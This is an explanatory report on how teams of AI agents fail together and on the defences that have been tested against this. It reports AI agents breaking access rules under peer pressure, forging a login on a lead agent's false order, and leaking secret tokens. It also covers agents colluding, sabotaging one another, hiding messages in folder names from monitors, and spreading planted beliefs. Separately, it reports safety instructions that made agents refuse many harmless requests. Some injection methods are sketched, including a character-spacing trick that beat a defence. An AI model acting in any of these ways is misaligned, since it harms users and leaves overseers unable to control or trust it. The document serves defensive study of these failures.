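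Two of Anthropic's other examples are harder to classify. The agents that all defected at once in the repeated prisoner's dilemma had settled on the same strategy, and a coalition looking after its members would have avoided it. But they could also communicate and react to earlier rounds, so their choices weren't fully independent. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests. The agents may have started with the same idea, but a crowded queue also gives an agent a reason to ask more often, so each was probably responding to the others as well. Matching prices are also ambiguous, since identical models can arrive at the same price independently.

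A coalition that wanted to block the queue would have flooded it in much the same way. Identical choices can also defeat a safeguard that relies on independent judgement. Suppose two agents must approve each payment, and each misses a forged invoice with probability p. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between their misses, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if both always miss the same invoices. Then

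chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

If two approvers each miss a forgery with probability p = 5%, an invented figure, both miss it 0.25% of the time when the correlation ρ between their misses is 0, 2.6% when it is 0.5, and 5% when it is 1. When ρ is 1, the second approval adds no protection, and a forgery succeeds as often as it would if the second approver were an accomplice who always agreed with the first.

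However, copies of a model don't always act alike. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that all 100 agents in the DeepMind experiment with the shared library ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had the same instructions not to cheat. Some used the exploit, but others checked suspicious proofs, filed complaints and suggested fixes. By then they had worked on different problems and read different messages. Anthropic expects agents to vary more outside the laboratory, where they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude, but still less than people do.

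### Following what peers do

The most direct test of copying comes from the security company Check Point, in October 2026. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes how the company put an agent on a finance team and barred it from a folder that held a file it needed for a report. To obey, the agent had to say it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it read a board with updates from ten teammates. The researchers scripted every update, so they could change one message at a time and repeat each version hundreds of times.

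In some versions, teammates argued for opening the folder. In others, they first promised to obey the rule, then reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to do the same.

| What the agent read | Opened the folder | Opened it in the comparison runs |
|---|---|---|
| Teammates insisted that the ban had been lifted | 11% | 33% |
| Teammates argued that the benefits outweighed the costs | 9% | 33% |
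| A teammate asked for a favour in return | 17% | 33% |
| One teammate reversed | 48% | 33% |
| Four teammates reversed | 74% | 44% |
| Eight teammates reversed | 98% | 44% |

Violations fell when teammates insisted that the ban had been lifted, even though those teammates also claimed that several of them had already read the file. The agent therefore didn't simply copy every breach it heard about. Laurmaa suggests that a change of mind signals new information, while someone who pushes for a violation from the start is easier to recognise as applying pressure. That is plausible, but the teammates who reversed their position also applied no pressure, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered more.

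It can be sensible for an agent to follow a teammate that has changed its mind. Suppose an agent sees a 10% chance that the ban has been lifted, and thinks each teammate is twice as likely to reverse its decision if the ban has been lifted than if it hasn't. Five independent reversals multiply the odds by 2⁵, from 1:9 to 32:9, which is a probability of 78%. But if the five teammates run on the same model and read the same board, they may all have reversed for the same reason. Five reversals are then little more evidence than one, and the probability is closer to 18%. An agent that treats those reversals as independent will be far too confident that the ban has been lifted.

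In its own records of more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, the agent never named a teammate as a reason. But it gave no explanation in about 90% of these cases, so the finding rests on the remaining 40 or so, where it cited an unverified message that the ban had been lifted. The reversals may have made that message more believable, in which case the agent's explanation was incomplete but not false.

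Check Point also adjusted the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time, where a small push has the most visible effect. Four reversals multiplied the odds of a violation by about 3.6. If they had the same effect on an agent that breaks a rule 1% of the time, its rate would rise only to 3.5%, although eight reversals would raise it to 39%. These figures are not forecasts, because the effect may well differ for an agent that rarely breaks the rule.

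The starting rate matters even more for a chain reaction. In a follow-up, messages from agents that had actually broken the rule were as influential as the scripted ones. If eleven copies of the tested agent shared a board, about five would open the folder without any prompting, and their reports could push the rate among the rest above 74%. With a starting rate of 1%, there would usually be no violation to copy.

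The company tested one unnamed model and sells software that blocks agents from taking forbidden actions. @IT's *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた* rightly cautions that the 98% violation rate applies to particular conditions. The comparison between versions of the experiment is still useful because only the teammates' messages changed.

Other models respond differently to their peers. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes a test by AE Studio in which coding agents had to repair a program while guarding a secret token. A forum of 24 other agents had the solution, but demanded the token and required newcomers to run a setup script. The agents leaked the token in 15% of runs and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on ordinary forums. The direct demand may have worked because it came with something the agents needed. But GPT-6.1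 Sol refused in all 50 of its trials. Of 43 agents that gave up the token, only 8 told their users without being asked, though all 43 admitted it when asked.

Peers can also mislead an agent when there is no rule to break. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts known to the whole group favoured the worse option, but each agent had private facts that together pointed to the better one. A single agent given all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups on Mythos 5 voted for the better option about 85% of the time, while groups on the other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time. Some agents may never have shared their private facts, so the results don't measure conformity alone.

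De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied conformity more directly in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* by simulating how opinions spread. They found that conformity can drive a population of individually aligned agents into a harmful position and keep it there. Once most agents hold the position, each has little reason to change because it sees a majority in favour. Group size may limit the effect. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* reports related work by De Marzo's team in which the majority's influence weakened as groups grew, until large groups split into factions. The strongest models, however, stayed coordinated in groups of over a thousand.

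### Taking work from other agents

Training may be a simpler explanation for why agents obey other agents. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that subagent training, which prepares a model to work under an orchestrator, played an important role in making its agents defer to one another.

During this kind of training, a message from another agent usually contains a legitimate assignment, and the model is rewarded for completing it. Unless the training also includes messages that the model should refuse, the model has little reason to learn who is entitled to give it work, and it may treat a stranger's post as an assignment. Anderson reports OpenAI's view without describing an experiment that supports it. OpenAI knows its own training best, but it also has some incentive to favor a cause that it can fix by changing one part of that training.

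A test by the security company Irregular shows what such deference can look like. The Greek broadcaster Skai reports that a lead agent, told to be a strict manager, asked a subagent for information from a restricted document. The subagent replied that only administrators could open it. The lead agent then claimed that the board of directors was furious and ordered the subagent to use any weakness it could find. The claim was false, but the subagent obeyed and used a forged login to get the document. We can't tell from the test why it obeyed, because ordinary training to follow instructions could have the same result.

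Orders can also combine with other influences. Song (2026), in *승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개*, reports on a study that tested six models by exposing agents to bad advice from a peer, memories of past exceptions and a superior's order to act first and get approval later. The agents disclosed confidential information without permission in 16.5% of tasks with none of these influences, 60.1% with two and 50.3% with all three, so the influences don't simply add up. These figures also don't show how much the order contributed.

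To test OpenAI's explanation, a developer could train two copies of a model identically, except that only one practises as a subagent. Each copy would then receive a task and a message from another agent telling it to drop that task. The message shouldn't mention what other agents have done, so that copying couldn't explain the result. The sender could be the agent's orchestrator, a teammate or a stranger. Obeying the orchestrator is part of a subagent's job, so the important comparison is how often each copy obeys a stranger.

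Copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission, and Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way. He proposes confirming this as an easier first step, which would help researchers compare how readily the behaviour emerges under different training. He would be less worried if subagent training explained most of the behaviour than if models had learned to join forces as a general strategy for succeeding at tasks.

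### Beliefs and biases that pass between agents

An agent can adopt a peer's goal as well as copy a single action. In the shared coding project run by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the self-spreading beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of one country or of AI. The researchers counted an agent as converted only if it clearly argued for the belief in its own memory file. Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than harmless ones, but even a harmless belief could disrupt the work. In one run, agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned their programming tasks to design software for translating whale calls.

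With Gemini 3 Flash, the harmful beliefs also led to collusion. Converted agents discussed how to isolate or "purge" teammates who hadn't adopted the belief, and one told another to lock a supposed enemy out of the code. Sometimes neither agent had started with the belief, so the agent that introduced it wasn't directing all of the collusion. Seriously harmful actions were rare. In the AI-supremacy runs, for example, agents sent a command to the cloud service behind their machine in 1 of 20 trials.

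In the separate tests where agents met in pairs, those without a task or a defined role were the most susceptible to the text. Having a task helped mainly because carriers got distracted and forgot to pass the text on. The short warning still worked after the researchers evolved new texts to overcome it, and some warned agents persuaded carriers to delete the text.

Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore consider these texts relatively easy to defend against for now. Anderson suggests that this result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate realistic spread. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) later gave another reason for caution. It found that every frontier model tested could pass a misaligned goal to later agents through memory, and that the defences only partly stopped it.

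A warning also works only if the agent recognises a suspicious idea, which may be impossible if the message never mentions it. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) exploited odd associations inside a model. For example, telling the model to love the number 613 also makes it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The researchers tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers to find the strongest associations. They then told the first agent in a chain of six to favour one of these numbers and spread its preference along the chain. They excluded the few conversations that mentioned the animal.

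Conversations about random numbers also changed the agents' answers, so those conversations are the fairest baseline. On average, the ten numbers linked to lions made the first agent name a lion about 20 times as often as random numbers did, and the sixth agent about twice as often. The effect was still statistically significant in the sixth agent for three of ten animals.

The harm was much smaller. In a chain of three agents, the researchers used numbers linked to true or false answers on a test of common misconceptions. The third agent scored 74.2% after the "truthful" numbers and 73.8% after the "deceitful" ones. The model scored 78.7% without the conversation, so the distraction of discussing a number lowered the score more than the hidden association did. The researchers used only two small models, and the first agent was explicitly told to promote its number. The result is relevant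 to groups of copies because the associations are specific to a model. An agent running on a different model could repeat the number without picking up the same bias.

### When one cause affects many agents

Shared causes change how failures are distributed, even if they don't make an individual agent fail more often. Suppose a company runs 100 agents, and each has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake on any given day. The company would see an average of one mistake a day. If the mistakes are independent, ten or more would almost never happen on the same day. But if they all come from one trigger that appears every hundredth day, the company would see no mistakes for 99 days and then 100 at once. Tests of single agents would find a 1% failure rate in both cases.

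Such a trigger could be a message that spreads between agents, but the agents don't have to communicate. Anderson points out that many agents at an AI company may work in the same code repository or visit the same website. If something there makes one agent misbehave, it could affect every other agent that reads it.

Training is an even broader shared cause, because it affects every copy of a model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Agents that learned to do this might take the same opportunity without copying or obeying anyone. Once some of them report success, others that would have hesitated on their own could copy them.

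Anderson considers these failures less dangerous than a group of agents with a shared secret plan, but he thinks AI companies underestimate them. One reason is that some arguments that current models are safe rest on evidence that the models don't pursue one hidden goal in every situation. Agents can fail together without such a goal, because of something they have all just read.

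## Design faults and tested defences

A defence has to address the design fault that allowed the failure. For example, filtering out injected instructions does not remove a joint bonus that rewards agents for skipping checks. The table lists seven design faults, the failures they permit, and a remedy for each.

| Design fault | Failure it permits | Remedy | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
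| Agents trust peer messages by default | An injected instruction spreads, or one agent borrows another's permissions | Labelled or signed messages, warnings, a permission check at every sensitive step | Several tests, mostly on 2024 models |
| Agents have more tool rights than their jobs need | One compromised agent can read, change or send almost anything | Rights limited by role | One test on one system |
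| All agents can write to the same store | False or hostile text reaches every agent and outlasts the attack | A record of who wrote each entry, and reference data that agents can't change | One small test of unchangeable data |
| Agents have private channels | A coalition can plan unseen | A monitor that reads the channel and reports to the whole team | One test, on agents told to collude |
| Tasks are impossible and agents can't report it | Agents look for ways to cheat and recruit each other | Credit for a correct report, and a person who reads it | Inferred from the attack on Hugging Face |
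| Many agents are identical | They all make the same mistake, including the ones meant to catch it | Different models, and votes cast before agents see each other's answers | Mixed |
| Incentives reward collusion | Agents skip checks or keep prices high | A different reward, or a rule that software outside the agents enforces | Different wording lowered prices, but not to the competitive level |

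### Labels on messages

Lee and Tiwari tested a simple remedy for misplaced trust, in which the program around the agents puts the sender's name in front of every message so that the next agent can tell another agent's output from the user's request. This tagging reduced the success of their self-replicating attack by only 5%. An agent can recognise that a text came from an email and still follow an instruction in it. Ye and colleagues' work also suggests that the style of a text can weaken a label's effect when a model works out who is speaking.

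Tagging was much more useful when combined with other defences. An "instruction defence" tells the agent never to modify the user's instructions, and with tagging it cut the attack's success rate to 3%. A "sandwich" puts the user's request before and after the other agent's message. Alone, it let nearly every attack through, but adding tagging cut the success rate to 16%. This is probably because an order to protect the user's request only helps if the agent can tell which text is the user's.

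The best combination, tagging plus "marking", which inserts a special symbol to set agents' text apart from the user's, stopped every attack. Marking alone also stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded once Lee and Tiwari put an extra character between the words of the injected text. A defence that stops every attack in a fixed set can therefore fail after one small change to the attacks. They acknowledge that attack texts generated by an algorithm may get past tagging too, and they didn't measure whether any of these defences made the agents worse at ordinary work.

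### Warnings and false memories

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) mainly studied how much defences hinder agents' ordinary work. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a project manager and one that controlled a robot. Once the agents were working, the researchers sent one of the other five a malicious instruction meant to make the robot mix chemicals that would explode. They used 12 versions of the instruction, three times each, on five OpenAI models from 2024.

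The researchers tested two kinds of defence on all the agents. Safety instructions added a general warning to the system prompt. "Vaccines" gave each agent a false memory of receiving a malicious message and handling it safely. The remembered messages had nothing to do with explosions; one asked the agent to send the laboratory's microscope to a stranger's address. Both defences came in a passive version, where the agent only refuses, and an active version, where it also warns the others.

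In a separate test, the researchers measured cooperation by sending agents unusual but harmless requests and counting how many they carried out.

| Defence | Explosions in 180 runs | Harmless requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 87% |
| Passive instructions | 23 | 52% |
| Active instructions | 22 | 61% |
| Passive vaccine | 30 | 88% |
| Active vaccine | 18 | 88% |

The safety instructions nearly halved the number of explosions, but they also made agents refuse many legitimate requests. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, they prevented every explosion, but the model carried out only 26% of harmless requests with the passive instructions and 17% with the active ones, down from 92%. A laboratory manager might reasonably prefer a small risk of attack to a team of agents that refuses most unusual requests.

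The vaccines did not reduce collaboration on average, which doesn't fit the paper's general claim that its defences tend to do so. This may be because an example shows an agent what a malicious message looks like, while an agent given only a general warning has to guess and so refuses anything odd. The active vaccine also had the fewest explosions, but its lead over the instructions is small enough to be due to chance. The passive vaccine's improvement over no defence could also be due to chance.

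The averages combine results that differ widely between models. With GPT-4o-mini, the laboratory exploded in 18 of 36 runs with no defence, 18 with the passive vaccine and 5 with the active vaccine. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, explosions rose from 5 with no defence to 10 with passive instructions and 12 with active instructions. A company would therefore need to retest its defences whenever it changed models.

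Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple attacks and that accepting odd requests is only a proxy for working well together. They also didn't redesign the attacks to get around the vaccines. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' tests on newer models, the short warning stopped nearly all spread. That is encouraging, but Peigné and colleagues' results are a good reason to check how many legitimate messages such a warning would also block.

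### Four defences on one system

Prompts and memories only make an agent less likely to obey injected instructions. Paul and Nandy also tested defences in the software around the agents, using the six-agent financial team described earlier. They listed 14 routes of attack: three through the user's input, four through tool outputs, four through messages between agents and three through the orchestrator. Even with rules in their system prompts, four of the six agents could be made to exceed their role in at least one way. Adding four further defences reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

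The first defence was to sign messages and track where their contents came from. In a typical signing scheme, each agent's program uses a secret key to compute a code from the message. The recipient's program checks the code, and the check fails if anyone has altered the message or sent it under a false name. Unlike a tag, a signature can't be forged just by writing text. This defence reduced injection through messages by 91%, which would bring the 31% success rate reported earlier down to about 3%.

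A signature proves who sent a message but not that the message is true. In the invoice team, the compromised reading agent would sign its false note with its own valid key. Tracking the source would show the paying agent that the claim of a matching order came from the invoice itself. Agents can also fail to use a check, as at least one of OpenAI's agents did, so the surrounding program should run it.

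Paul and Nandy also cleaned the text that entered and left each agent, which cut injection through tool outputs by 78%. That would reduce the earlier rate of 43% to about 9%. Some injections still get through because software can't reliably recognise every instruction in ordinary language. Reid and colleagues recommend a stricter version, the "structured handoff", in which agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing free text. The reading agent could pass on a supplier, an amount and an order number, but there would be no field for a hidden sentence. But the team would also lose the reading agent's note on anything odd, and a false order number would still fit its field.

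Limiting each agent's tools to its role completely stopped privilege escalation (gaining rights an agent shouldn't have). This protection holds no matter what an agent reads, because it can't use a tool it doesn't have. But role limits wouldn't have stopped the data theft in Lee and Tiwari's example, where every agent used only the tools its job required. For such cases, Reid and colleagues suggest also requiring agents to pass on only the rights needed for the work they delegate, and having the system check at each privileged action that the person in charge approved it.

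They also describe a way to keep sensitive data from the agents. The agents work with placeholders, and a trusted program substitutes the real values only after checking that the agents may output them. A hijacked database manager could then pass on only a list of placeholders. In a related design, an agent writes a script to process the data instead of reading it. A special interpreter runs the script, tracks where each value came from and blocks any transfer to an unauthorised destination. This design probably suits routine work best, since the script is harder to write in advance when the next step depends on what a document says.

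The last of Paul and Nandy's defences looked for unusual patterns in the agents' communication and caught 84% of attempts to spread an attack through the orchestrator. How much work such a detector creates for investigators depends on its false alarms. To take invented figures, suppose a team of agents sends 10,000 messages a day, 10 of them malicious, and the detector also flags 1% of the normal ones. It would catch about 8 malicious messages and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 13 would be real. Attacks are rare in most systems, so even a good detector can raise more false alarms than people can investigate.

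The drop to 4.2% is good evidence that layers of defence can stop most of a known set of attacks. It is weak evidence about other systems, because the same two researchers built both the attacks and the defences, and the result comes from one system with 2024 models. In their abstract, they mention neither attackers who adapted to the defences nor any cost to normal work. An attacker could also keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of success after 2 attempts at the original rate and after 17 at the new one. This improvement is substantial if someone notices the first 16 attempts, but small if an attacker can send thousands of emails unnoticed.

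### Reading private channels and checking claims

Most of these defences look for text from an outsider, which is absent when agents collude without an attacker. Nakamura and colleagues tested two remedies aimed at the coalition itself, both in the small cooperative tasks described earlier.

In the first test, two GPT-5.4-mini agents shared a private channel while a team divided up software tasks. A monitor running on the same model read the channel and, when it found the pair coordinating over who would take which task, posted a report on the board that everyone could read. The researchers ran 40 versions of the task with and without the monitor. With the monitor, coalition advantage, which measures how much better the pair did than the others, fell from 3.80 to 0.42. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.71 to 6.06, so the monitor almost certainly helped, but how much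 is uncertain.

However, these agents were told to collude, so the result doesn't show that monitoring would prevent unprompted collusion, which may leave no incriminating message. It also isn't clear why the monitor worked. The other agents may have used its reports to protect themselves, or the pair may have changed their plans once those plans became public.

The monitor could also raise false alarms, because its instructions were to flag any private agreement about tasks, whether or not it affected anyone else. Two agents that agreed not to duplicate each other's work would count as a coalition. Nakamura and colleagues don't report how often the monitor flagged ordinary teamwork or what happened to the whole team's score.

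A monitor can read only the channels its designers know about. OpenAI's agents sent messages in folder names, which nobody had set up as a channel. Reid and colleagues add that monitoring may push agents toward coded messages if it conflicts with their goals. They suggest having a program paraphrase messages between agents, which can block many but not all hidden codes. They also advise against using a monitor's scores to train the agents it watches, because that would reward the agents for evading it.

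In the second test, which used the meeting task, colluding agents falsely told everyone that a colleague was away all week. In one condition, Nakamura and colleagues gave every agent a read-only record of that colleague's real availability. Agents accepted the lie in 8 of 40 cases without the record and in none with it. They received about as many lies in both conditions, so the record explains the difference. If the record had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance in only about 1 in 200 experiments.

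The record unsurprisingly helped, since it put the correct answer in front of every agent. It is harder to have such a record for the claims that matter. A permission system can show whether a ban has been lifted, which was the doubtful claim in Check Point's experiment, and a purchasing database can show whether an order exists, but no database can show whether a supplier's excuse is honest.

Agents must also be unable to write to the record. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet found no list and created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them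 it wasn't real. A label showing who created the file, and from what, might have exposed the mistake early.

### Suspicion and the one agent that is right

Citing two experiments, Anthropic argues that making agents more suspicious of each other would fix one problem but make another worse.

The first experiment tested whether agents notice that a source is lying. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, without seeing the routes. It relied on four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that any source might be unreliable. The overlap made the lies detectable, since a false report would sooner or later contradict an honest one. Anthropic compared the agents with two simple policies, believing every scout and ignoring a scout after two others had contradicted it.

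As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better. An agent that trusts everyone does badly on this test and would do better if it were more suspicious.

In the second experiment, the group decision described earlier, the opposite mistake led to failure. The decisive facts were split among four agents, and a group could succeed only if an agent recognised that its private fact mattered, said so despite the apparent consensus, and the others believed it. In 400 runs per model, only groups running on Mythos 5 usually succeeded.

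An agent that is lying and an agent that knows something the others don't can look the same to the rest of a team, because both contradict what the others believe. Suppose only the invoice team's reading agent notices that a supplier's bank account has changed. The other agents may pay a fraudster if they discount lone warnings, but if they act on every one, a single compromised agent can stop all payments.

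Anthropic inferred the trade-off rather than measuring it, because it didn't repeat both experiments with more suspicious versions of the same agents. The laboratory simulation by Peigné and colleagues comes closer to a direct test. Their safety instructions made agents warier of both malicious messages and harmless but unusual ones, and the agents would probably also resist a correct but surprising warning from another agent.

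The trade-off doesn't apply equally to every improvement, though. Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, and the vaccines prevented explosions without making agents less cooperative. Agents can apparently get better at telling the two cases apart, but a general instruction to be suspicious doesn't teach them to.

People also adjust how much they trust each other. Anthropic points to reputations, which liars risk losing, and to courts, which discount the testimony of interested parties but protect a lone witness. Agents have few equivalents. A company could record how often each agent's claims proved correct, but a new copy would have no record. An attacker could also behave well for a month and then exploit the trust an agent had earned.

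### Faults in the task, the team and the reward

Some faults remain even if every message is honest. For impossible tasks like OpenAI's, an obvious remedy is to accept "this can't be done" as an answer and make sure someone reads it.

Designers would need to set the reward for such a report carefully. If a solution earned 1 point and any report earned 0.3, an agent that maximised its score would give up on every task it had less than a 30% chance of solving. Rewarding only correct reports would prevent this, but somebody would have to check them, which would have been hard with ExploitGym's tasks.

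Anthropic tested a similar fault by giving agents incompatible orders. Three agents had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. All the models soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began sabotaging one another, for example by disabling accounts or running scripts that repeatedly killed the others' programs. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of their 120 runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't settle within four hours.

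In many of the truces, the agents cleaned up their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene. So some models will ask for help without being told to, but only after doing damage. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their users' orders. This ended the fight but let the agents decide which user would get what they asked for. An easy way to reach the users at the first sign of conflict might have prevented both the sabotage and the contests, though the experiment didn't test one.

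Mixing models, the usual remedy for identical agents, helps less than one might expect. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In the AI Village, the false belief about the contact list spread even though the agents came from different companies. In Lee's pricing experiments, markets with mixed models were not reliably more competitive.

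Reid and colleagues suggest other ways to keep votes independent. Agents can answer before seeing the others' answers, speak in a different order each time, or face a peer whose role is to disagree. These measures reduce copying, but they can't help when all the agents share the same blind spot.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents that flood a shared queue could agree on rules. Competing sellers could use the same forum to agree on a price floor, and any agent that can post there can also spread an injected instruction. A fixed limit on requests, enforced by the queue's software, would be safer because it doesn't require the agents to communicate.

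Enforcing rules outside the agents also seems better when incentives reward collusion. An explicit ban didn't stop the Claude agents in Emergence AI's town from trying to contact outsiders, and rewording the instructions didn't make Fish and colleagues' market fully competitive. The order-number check suggested earlier for the invoice team's bank software would work whatever the agents' bonus encouraged them to do. But such a rule only works when software can recognise the forbidden act, and a high price looks the same whether sellers reached it through collusion or poor judgement.

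### What companies should do before and after deployment

In their August 2026 study for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues offer companies a set of controls to choose from but deliberately require none of them. A failed room booking and a failed bank transfer need different precautions, so each company has to weigh the likely harm against the cost of preventing it.

They first ask a company to work out how much control it has over the agents involved. It may govern every agent itself, share rules with other organisations, or send its agents into an open environment where no one is in charge. The company is less able to fix a failure alone in each successive case. It can also misjudge its position, because a service built for human customers has to deal with an outside agent as soon as a customer sends one.

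For a company that governs all its agents, the suggested controls cover four practices:

- Attribution: give every running agent its own identity, tied to a named person who answers for it, and log the full chain of messages and actions.
- Authorisation: narrow an agent's rights each time it delegates work, and make sure that shutting down an orchestrator also shuts down its subagents.
- Oversight: limit how many decisions each reviewer has to check, and give reviewers the power to stop agents and undo their actions.
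- Evaluation: test the whole system in conditions close to real use, because agents that pass their own tests can still fail together.

Two of the recommendations would produce evidence that most companies lack. One is to slip known errors into decisions awaiting human approval and count how many the reviewers catch. The other is to break parts of the system on purpose, for instance by corrupting a message between two agents, and see whether the damage spreads. Reid and colleagues suggest starting with a few agents in a closed environment and adding more as confidence grows.

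They also recommend asking whether the job needs an autonomous agent, since a fixed sequence of model calls may do it with fewer ways to fail. Companies often end up with something similar because risk assessors are reluctant to approve a system whose possible actions they can't list. The companies restrict what the system can do until an ordinary assessment covers it, which makes deployment possible, but mostly for narrow, procedural tasks.
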